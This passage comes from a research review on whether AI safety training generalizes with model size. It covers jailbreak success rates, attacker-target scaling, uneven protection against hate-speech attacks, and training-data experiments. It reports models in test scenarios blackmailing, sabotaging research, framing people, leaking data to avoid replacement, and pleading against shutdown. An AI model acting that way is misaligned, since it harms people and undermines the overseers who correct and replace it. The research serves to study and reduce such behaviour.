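| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% | 6.0 |

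The second column of percentages is some of the clearest evidence that larger models resist jailbreaks better. But the larger models also did better on plain requests, so the last column separates the two effects by comparing the odds of success (successes divided by failures) with and without jailbreaks. For Qwen2.5 72B, jailbreaks raised the odds about eightfold, from 0.018 to 0.144.

Jailbreaks multiply the odds of a harmful reply somewhat less for larger models than for smaller ones, but the gap would probably be far wider if larger models were much better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. Pal also calculates that the average difference would almost vanish if the automatic judge had wrongly marked 1% of safe replies as harmful and missed a tenth of the harmful ones. So most of the larger models' advantage under attack may be the advantage they already had on plain requests.

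Some of the small models' failures may not be real either. The judge agreed less often with a human checker on the models with the highest attack success rates, which also gave more incoherent replies. As a stress test, Pal subtracted all incoherent replies from the success counts, as if the judge had wrongly counted every one as a success. Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B then had almost equal attack success rates.

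The remaining large drop is between the models that Pal ran locally in compressed form and those that outside companies hosted. The hosted models may have had extra filters, and they used different settings for generating text. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown how much these differences matter. The large Llama model also belongs to a different generation from the two small ones.

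Other comparisons within model families have found different trends. Pal cites HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark that found no relation between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal also cites a later study in which one attack's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models were mid-sized, with 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma.

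Models that score answers don't become steadily more robust as they grow either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three such models from one series, all trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as the models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Developers who use such models to provide rewards in training therefore can't assume a larger one will be harder to fool.

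### Models too weak to attack

A jailbreak can fail because the model refuses, or because the model doesn't understand what the attacker wants. Only a refusal is evidence of safety. In simplified form:

*success rate = share of attacks understood × (1 − share of those refused)*

Both shares tend to rise with size, and they pull the success rate in opposite directions. With invented numbers:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
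|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks understood | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| Refused, of those understood | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate | 24% | 48% | 19% |

The medium model is the easiest to attack, although it refuses the attacks it understands at twice the small model's rate. This could produce a pattern like the one in *JailBound*, which attributes its results more generally to an interaction between size, architecture and safety training.

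*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) provides direct evidence that weak models can look safe. It covers 63 models with up to about 5 billion parameters. Size had almost no correlation with the average attack success rate (+0.11), but larger models were significantly more vulnerable to two attacks written in meaningful language. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks best also gave the least relevant replies, which suggests that they had lost track of the request.

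A larger model can have a clear advantage on plain harmful requests, which are easier to understand. In the same evaluation, a 12-billion-parameter StableLM model gave harmful answers to 19% of plain requests, compared with 76% for a 1.6-billion-parameter version. Most of that advantage disappeared against more sophisticated attacks.

Weak agents can look safe because they are not capable enough to carry out an attack. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that attacks on an agent built on Qwen3-0.6B succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the agent completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks.

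### When capability reaches further than safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave the best-known argument that size could make jailbreaks worse. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered. When a harmful request is written in a form that relies on one of these abilities, the model may answer as though it had no safety training. They call this mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the argument for newer models and adds that models trained on limited data tend to overfit to its patterns.

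A larger model can handle more kinds of input, so the range of inputs that its safety training doesn't cover may also grow. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow requests in a certain unusual form that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but with weaker safeguards than it applied to ordinary requests. Some other attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two models also differ in much more than size, and OpenAI has not published their training data, so this example only illustrates the argument.

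The small language models in the 2025 evaluation provide some further support. They were hardly vulnerable to harmful requests in languages with little training text, mainly because they could not understand those languages. A larger model of the same kind would understand more of the requests and depend on its safety training to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger models will not guarantee that safety training generalizes as widely as other abilities. This claim is weaker than predicting that larger models must become less safe. If larger models also learn more abstractly from safety examples, safety training will cover more situations too, and the outcome will depend on whether that coverage grows faster than the models' other abilities.

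Even if safety training keeps pace with a model's capabilities on average, a larger model may have more weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. Suppose a small model can handle 100 kinds of input and behaves safely on 90 of them, while a larger model can handle 200 and behaves safely on 185. The larger model is safer on average (92.5% against 90%), but it has 15 weaknesses instead of 10. A benchmark that samples inputs at random would favour the larger model, even though an attacker who can search for weaknesses needs to find only one.

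The ability to learn from examples in the prompt may also work against safety. Howe and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that attacks that rely on this ability often work better on larger models. In other settings, however, greater capability can make a model harder to mislead. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models on ordinary tasks with some wrong examples in the prompt. Among models that could do the tasks at all, resistance to the wrong examples tended to rise with capacity, although a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

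Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter cannot flag a request that only the model can read.

### Attackers become more capable too

The studies so far mostly used the same attacks on every model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, also varied the attacker. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of language models and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

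More capable targets were generally harder to break, and more capable attackers succeeded more often, but the capability gap between attacker and target mattered most. As the target improved, the attacker's success rate declined gradually until the target became the more capable of the two, then fell quickly. An attacker, human or model, whose ability stays the same should therefore become less effective against newer models, while models already in use become easier to attack as better attackers appear.

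Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety tuning. They excluded these models when fitting the trend for targets. The trend also relates robustness to capability, which depends on more than model size.

The relation almost disappears with human attackers. In a large public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), more capable models were at most slightly harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped analyse the results, calculates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into their defences.

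These findings may be compatible. Skilled people were probably at least as capable as many of the models they attacked, and in that range Panfilov and colleagues also found only a gradual decline. The competition also compared models from many companies, and differences in the companies' safety work could hide an effect of size. Even within one company, newer models are not always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 8.19% of attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against its predecessor, Fable 5.

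### Safety that depends on the target of the abuse

A model that has learned to reject hatred in general should protect every demographic group about equally, while one that has learned a list of special cases may not. An overall jailbreak success rate cannot distinguish the two. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models with about 44,000 prompts in English and Portuguese, each meant to elicit hate speech against one of 16 groups.

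Only a few of the 14 models came close to protecting all groups equally, and those resisted few attacks on any group. The conference abstract, *The Selective Safety Trap*, reports that the share of attacks a model resisted differed by up to 33% between groups, while the full paper reports up to 42%. Models tended to resist attacks on Black people more often than average, and attacks on people with disabilities less often.

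The gap in protection between demographic groups widened with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the average share of attacks resisted rose from 2% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model resisted 31% of attacks targeting Black people, but only 7% of those targeting people with mental disabilities and 8% of those targeting people with physical disabilities. The standard deviation between groups grew from 0.004 in the smaller model to 0.062 in the larger one.

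The gap between groups was almost certain to widen somewhat, because a model that resists almost no attacks cannot treat groups very differently. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Resistance must have started near 2% for every group, yet as Qwen3 models grew, the odds of resisting an attack rose roughly 22-fold for attacks targeting Black people and only about fourfold for those targeting people with disabilities.

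Brito and colleagues interpret this as memorised protection for groups that feature prominently in American public debate. The Portuguese results complicate that interpretation, because models favoured much the same groups in both languages, though less strongly in Portuguese. The protection therefore can't depend only on English words. It seems to transfer across languages by meaning but still cover only a narrow range of groups.

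A model did not need to be large to do well. Llama 3.2 1B resisted 36% of the attacks, more than twice as many as Qwen3 32B. Brito and colleagues then trained the Llama model further on pairs of refusals and harmful answers, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its resistance to attacks on that group rose from 32% to 73%. When they instead left out one type of attack, resistance to that type rose from 6% to 39%.

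Both gains suggest that a small model can generalize well beyond its training examples if they are varied enough. But the researchers included no harmless prompts about the same groups, so the model might have learned to refuse any prompt that mentions a minority or is written in the style of the benchmark.

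## The view that training content matters more than model size

The small Llama model outdid a much larger Qwen model against hate speech. This is one example in favour of the third view, that how far safety training generalizes depends more on its content than on model size.

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most direct support, because they changed the training examples and kept the model the same. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average it misbehaved 22% of the time. Its pretraining finished before Anthropic published the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

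### Teaching the action and teaching the reason

The researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training the model on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of these, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well and fine-tuned the model on them, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

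The researchers then generated new answers to such scenarios with an instruction added to the system prompt. The most effective instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the scenario and the answer. As before, they kept only answers in which the assistant behaved well, but this time misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

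The actions in the two datasets were equally good, but the explanations differed. In one of the original transcripts, an AI that assesses fishing vessels discusses vessel safety and a rival system's flaws at length, then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In a transcript generated with the instruction, an AI could falsify data to correct an unfair comparison with other systems. It explains why that would be deceptive and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. These explanations appeared in the visible answers because the training data contained no hidden reasoning. The researchers repeated some measurements with 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

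| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma rather than the AI. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing faster action where the effects are small and reversible. Training on such conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about AIs in tempting situations. The ratio is approximate because both results are so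 close to zero that the tests can hardly distinguish them.

Conversations on the right subject did little unless the advice in them was also good. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

Surface generalization cannot easily explain these results. The near-copies looked most like the test and the advice looked least like it, yet the advice helped much more than the near-copies that showed only good actions. The experiment is good evidence that the content of the examples can determine whether a model of a given size learns something abstract.

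### Why the researchers needed a separate audit

Once a model has trained on near-copies of a test, the test has the same weakness as the familiar prompts in the email-hacking example. A developer who relied on the test might think the problem was solved and lose the main way of noticing that it was not.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour and doesn't resemble any of the training data. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit. Of the models they compared, the one trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result, ahead of one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies.

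A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on near-copies, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Because Opus and Sonnet are different classes of model, this comparison cannot separate the effect of content from that of size. The experiments on Sonnet 4 avoid this problem because they all started from the same model.

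### Constitution documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In the blackmail test, Claude may treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs often do in science fiction. This fits the influence-function results, in which a large model's plea against being shut down drew mostly on such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its earlier safety training was apparently tied to a surface feature, the name.

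To change those expectations, the researchers trained models on discussions of the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, papers or podcasts, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. Training on a large set of both kinds of text cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not aimed at blackmail and the constitution does not directly mention such scenarios. The 65% is higher than the earlier 22% because this experiment used a different starting point and a single kind of test, so the 19% does not mean that documents work less well than advice.

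The format of the training text mattered as well as its content. Models recalled the constitution less accurately when trained on the documents rewritten as chat questions and answers. Training on more documents also helped, and the blackmail rate was still falling at around 350 million tokens. In a smaller, Haiku-class model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers also tried a simpler way to address the missing tool use in the Claude 4 safety data. They added tool descriptions to chat-based training tasks and made the system prompts more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its behaviour as an agent improved somewhat faster than it did with the original tasks. This gives some support to the third view because it suggests that developers can widen what a model learns by varying the setting of existing examples.

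### Explaining the rules before showing the behaviour

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the value of explanations on open models. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about a model spec, which describes how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that showed the behaviour.

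The cheese experiment mentioned earlier used this method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A more realistic test used two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Each acted as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning conversations involved no such situation and no tools.

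| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaves | Qwen3-32B misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data the models needed. After midtraining on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations contained no written-out reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. These figures don't count the midtraining documents. With the most data, fine-tuning alone on conversations with reasoning matched midtraining on Qwen3-32B, as both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero.

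The sample-efficiency curve showed a similar pattern for model size, so better content and greater size may both reduce the number of examples a model needs. Researchers could then compare the two by how much each reduces that number. If good explanations cut the number of examples by a factor of 40 and a tenfold increase in size cut it by a factor of five, explanations would matter more over that range. No one has measured both reductions on the same safety task.

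The researchers also tested what kind of explanation helps by writing three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and a third used the same amount of extra text for more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, so reasons are not the only content that generalizes. Reasons did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. Similarly, the single-principle experiment had found that a broad principle generalized widely, but named traits gave more precise control.

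Google DeepMind reported in an informal research update that it had tried both Anthropic methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers fine-tuned the model on chat data much like the advice dataset, then tested it in settings such as long conversations with a deluded user and agent tasks with pressure to break rules. Fine-tuning improved all four measures of behaviour. Midtraining improved most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's general abilities. Early midtrained models could list the desired traits but did not yet show them reliably in conversation.

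Poor training content can easily teach the wrong lesson. In one of the failures, the team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but so many ended in a request for clarification that the model began to ask for one even when the question was "What is 1+1?". It had learned a habit the examples shared instead of the judgement they were supposed to teach. The remedy was to search the whole dataset for patterns that no single example would reveal.

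### Training on stories about good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied an earlier stage of training by changing the pretraining data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the data. In these documents, AIs faced temptations and chose well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

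The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, averaging about 2,800 documents per question on each side. The researchers held back the other questions, which came from textbook material.

| What the model read | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, held-back questions |
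|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the held-back questions, but the effect of the bad examples did not carry over. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. After the same fine-tuning, and with a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the model trained on ordinary text did so 34% of the time.

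These models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, so they only had to choose between two written options. The held-back questions are a fairly mild test of generalization, because they had the same format as the others and Claude Opus 4.5 generated both sets. Pretraining cost so much that the researchers trained each model only once.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up with harder tests. Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason through maths, coding and similar tasks, but left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

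On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions from textbook material. On most of the chat tests, which included deception in realistic conversations, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour, although the good examples did help on the blackmail test. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

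Both versions trained on documents about AI behaviour did at least as well on every chat test as the version that was not. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad AIs beat the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent in the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. Tice and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that the model they had trained on extra examples of bad behaviour behaved better after fine-tuning than the one they had trained on ordinary text, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

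The content of the documents mattered, but its effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. This is evidence against any simple version of the third view in which a model behaves like the characters it has read about. It is weaker evidence against the method of Li, Wichers and colleagues, who trained on documents that explained principles and then fine-tuned on examples of those principles in use. Documents alone had much less effect in their experiments too. OpenAI's pipeline had no such fine-tuning, so the documents had no later safety training to influence.

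That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with documents followed by fairly generic fine-tuning. Their documents were more varied and were about a constitution, whereas OpenAI used only the invented scenarios. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few. But Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from about 500 million tokens late in training, so too little text would explain OpenAI's result only if the amount mattered more in its model than in theirs.

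In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published its encouraging results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was making a general judgement and didn't compare model sizes, but it deserves some weight because it comes from the company with the strongest published results for the third view. Good content can make safety training generalize further, but developers apparently can't yet rely on it.

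### Comparisons across many models

All these experiments varied the data, but other researchers have compared finished models of many sizes and argued that training matters more than size. *aiXamine* scores 121 models in nine areas, including safety, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy and factual accuracy. Within model families, the average score rises quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and then levels off. Qwen3.5 improves from 59.0 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gains only about 3 more by 27 billion, a further increase in size of nearly sevenfold.

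The levelling off is in the average of all nine areas, which says little about safety training in particular. The separate scores for larger Qwen3.5 models are more relevant:

| Model | Average of nine areas | Safety | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.9 | 86.6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.3 | 85.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 75.0 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 76.1 | 85.4 | 99.2 |

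Safety does not improve with size in this range. The 35B and 122B models use only about 3 and 10 billion parameters per token, so in one sense they are smaller than their names suggest, but the 27B model has no advantage over the 9B model either. The jailbreak scores are less informative because they are already close to 100, and harder attacks might still show a difference between sizes.

*aiXamine* argues that training matters more than size by comparing versions of the same model with different further training. In one case, training on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut a robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6, a far larger gap than any between model sizes within a family. But this score measures whether a model can still do ordinary language tasks, such as judging sentiment, when someone has altered the wording. The further training was also meant to improve reasoning, not safety.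 The example shows that training can ruin robustness at a fixed size, but not that better safety data helps more than a larger model.

In a Huawei study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful requests. They scored each model by its result under the most successful of several added attacks, averaged over the five sets. They found no general relation between size and safety. In the Gemma family the larger model was safer, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1-distilled families, larger models tended to be less safe.

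The researchers conclude that reasoning ability, training data and training methods matter more than model size. They acknowledge that developers' safety data, methods and effort are not comparable across models, which weakens that conclusion considerably. If a company put more work into the safety of its small model, larger size would appear to reduce safety even if it improved it. The DeepSeek-R1-distilled models also differ in their base models, since DeepSeek built them from several Qwen and Llama models.

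Comparisons at a fixed size avoid some of these problems. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the unsafe responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to one kind of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The Qwen3 models can also run with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off, and this setting changes the apparent effect of size. On one set of requests without the added attacks, the results were:

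| Model | Unsafe responses, reasoning off | Unsafe responses, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 21.9% |

The larger model is slightly safer with reasoning off but clearly less safe with reasoning on, partly because Li, Zhen and colleagues count a response as unsafe if the reasoning contains harmful material, even when the final answer is a refusal. Comparing sizes in only one setting would miss this, and the difference between settings is larger than the difference between sizes.

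### What studies that vary only one factor can show

The third view makes a claim about two factors, so testing it properly would require changing both. Most of its best evidence comes from studies that changed only one:

| Study | Does size vary? | Does training content vary in a controlled way? |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | No systematic comparison | Yes |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | No, the 8B and 32B models had different tasks | Yes |
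| Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Tice and colleagues | No, 6.9B only | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes |
| *aiXamine* | Yes, within families | Only in versions of two base models |
| Li, Zhen and colleagues | Yes, along with many other differences | Only in a few pairs of models |

The first five studies can show how much training content affects a particular model, but not whether it has a larger effect than size. The last two can show that size alone does not predict safety among released models, but they have little control over what those models were trained on.

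The two factors may also depend on each other. Suppose researchers trained a small and a large model on the same scenarios, once with only the right actions and once with reasons added, and found these invented rates of misbehaviour:

| | Actions only | Actions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 34% |
| Large model | 36% | 6% |

Neither training content nor model size reduces misbehaviour much without the other, because only the large model can make use of the reasons in the better data. Including reasons cut the large model's misbehaviour by 30 points, and with the better data, the large model misbehaved 28 points less than the small one. Someone who varied only one factor might therefore conclude that it was the one that mattered.

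Two experiments described earlier give hints of this. The principle about the good of humanity and the first-person reflections that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining both seemed to help larger models more, though the larger model with the reflections was also trained on more text.

Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at different scales, but they report improvements in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, so the methods have at least kept working as models have become more capable. Tice and colleagues also call scaling an open question for their approach. They cite Ji and colleagues (2025), whose results suggest that tendencies from pretraining become harder to change with later training as models and their pretraining data grow. If that is right, choosing good pretraining text would matter most for the largest models, because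 their bad tendencies would be the hardest to correct with later safety training.

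## Whether influence results carry over to safety training

The evidence from influence functions is limited in a different way from the experiments on training content, because Grosse and colleagues studied models without any safety training. Their findings may not apply to refusals, even if they are all correct.

### What the estimates leave out

Grosse and colleagues studied models without safety training and searched only part of the pretraining text. They also concede that even their largest model was far smaller than the best models of 2023. Their influence estimates cover changes to each layer's multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately, but ignore changes to attention, which brings in information from other words. If safety training partly changes which words a model attends to, such as the words that reveal whose password a user wants, the method would miss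 that effect.

Influence functions also often predict the results of retraining large networks poorly. In the earlier two-parameter example, the formula almost matched actual retraining because the loss had a single lowest point and training had reached it. Large networks meet neither condition. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response.

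The proximal Bregman response starts from the finished model and looks for the parameters that minimise this sum:

*change in outputs on the old training data + ε × loss on the new text + (λ/2) × (distance the parameters move)²*

The first term is a Bregman divergence. If the loss is half the squared error, this is half the squared difference between the model's old and new outputs. It keeps the new outputs close to the old ones, even where the old ones were wrong. The last term discourages large changes to the parameters, and *λ* sets how strongly. When *ε* is zero, the best solution is no change, so the problem has a clear answer even for a model that stopped training early. As *ε* grows, the model learns the new text while changing as little else as possible.

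When a model is actually retrained, nothing keeps it close to its old outputs. An early text might help form a concept that thousands of later texts then build on. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such effects, including large reorganisations of what a network has learned, as in grokking. They tested the method's accuracy against the proximal Bregman response, which does keep the model close to its old outputs, so the tests could not reveal these errors.

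This limit may matter less for safety training than for pretraining. Fine-tuning also starts from a finished model, so a small change to that model is more like fine-tuning than pretraining from scratch. But ordinary fine-tuning makes many successive updates and does not hold the model to its old outputs on the pretraining text. The more fine-tuning changes the model, the less we can learn about the result from a local estimate.

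### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers can test influence estimates directly by removing the influential texts and training again, though this is practical only for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes such a test on 67-million-parameter models, using 15 points of grammar. Each point had pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as whether "themselves" or "itself" referred back to a plural subject. The researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the correct version. They excluded sentences that contained the construction being tested and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

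Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group, on all 15 points and from all five random starts. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less. Influence estimates can therefore identify text that matters in real training, at least for large groups of sentences and small models.

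The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did (1.15 to 1.33 times as much on the researchers' measure). But they were a median of 4.7 times as likely to share part of the construction's grammatical structure, on the 11 points where the researchers could compare this. So even a tiny model used something more abstract than shared words, whereas the 810-million-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied mostly seemed to match words.

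How researchers pose the query may explain part of this difference. The two sentences in a grammar pair share almost all their words, so comparing them cancels out most of the effect of vocabulary. Grosse and colleagues measured the probability of a whole response, which depends on every word. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that tracing a single response in this way favours training text with similar wording. This bias alone cannot explain why the results changed with model size, because the queries were the same at every size. But the smallest model may still have learned more structure than its most influential passages suggest.

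*Under the Influence* checks whether influential sentences have the property the model needed to learn. The researchers trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed the property. They used only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the first model probably learned what it needed from the removed sentences. The table shows how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property, with influence estimated by the best of three methods.

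| What the model had to learn | Influential sentences with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" is correct, "there are all cars" is not | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" is correct, "Which ran girls?" is not | Up to 51% |
| "Anymore" needs a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" is correct, "the boy hurt herself" is not | 30% |
| A fact, such as which country a capital belongs to | Up to 35% |

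Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact (such as Paris without France), and 19% mentioned both.

Readers of a list of influential passages can mistake a shared theme for the cause of the influence. The passages behind the shutdown dialogue share a theme of survival, for example, but another feature that often accompanies that theme may have made them influential. Only an experiment that separates the two could show which one mattered, and no one has run such an experiment on a model with 52 billion parameters.

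*Under the Influence* also says Grosse and colleagues found that influence comes from surface features rather than meaning. This is wrong as a summary of the whole study, whose main finding about size was that larger models generalize more abstractly. It does fit their smallest model, and the effect of word order shows that even the largest was sensitive to form. The limitations section of *Under the Influence* correctly cites the study for the trend toward abstraction in larger models and reports a similar trend in its own models. Those models are all smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues used, so the trend would predict a good deal of surface matching in them.

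### Why small models can predict large ones

If training data affected small and large models in exactly the same way, size could not change what they learn from it. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found that the effects are often similar. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. They measured each model's average loss on six sets of test text.

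A dataset that gave the 760-million-parameter model a low loss usually did the same for a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less computation. This was true even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The match was weaker on two sets of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest model, which was trained with 370 times less computation than the largest.

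This need not contradict Grosse and colleagues. Their smallest model had 810 million parameters, slightly more than the largest model that Khaddaj and colleagues trained, and the shift towards meaning appeared above that size. Average loss also shows whether a dataset helped, but not why. In the following table of invented numbers, the small model learns only from shared words, while the large one also learns from shared meaning:

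| Training data | Words shared with the test | Meaning shared with the test | Small model's loss | Large model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedia | Many | Much | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| English news | Some | Some | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Computer code | Few | Little | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Korean encyclopedia | Few | Much | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The two models learn in different ways, yet their losses have a correlation above 0.99 across the first three datasets. The Korean encyclopedia reveals the difference because it shares meaning with the test but few words, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.72. Khaddaj and colleagues did not choose their datasets to separate wording from meaning.

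They also found that the losses of small and large models moved together on most individual items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but less consistently on SQuAD. For image classifiers, they used smaller models to estimate which training images mattered to a large model. On one dataset, estimates from models up to 1,000 times smaller were nearly as accurate as estimates from the large model itself, scoring 0.19 against 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The most helpful training images also overlapped across model sizes. This counts against the idea that size changes what models learn from, but the scores are low and the result may not apply to language.

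A developer could therefore reasonably use small models to choose between broad collections of safety data. This would be riskier for examples that help by teaching a principle the small model cannot use, because the developer might discard data that would have helped the large model.

### Arithmetic at 7 and 35 billion parameters

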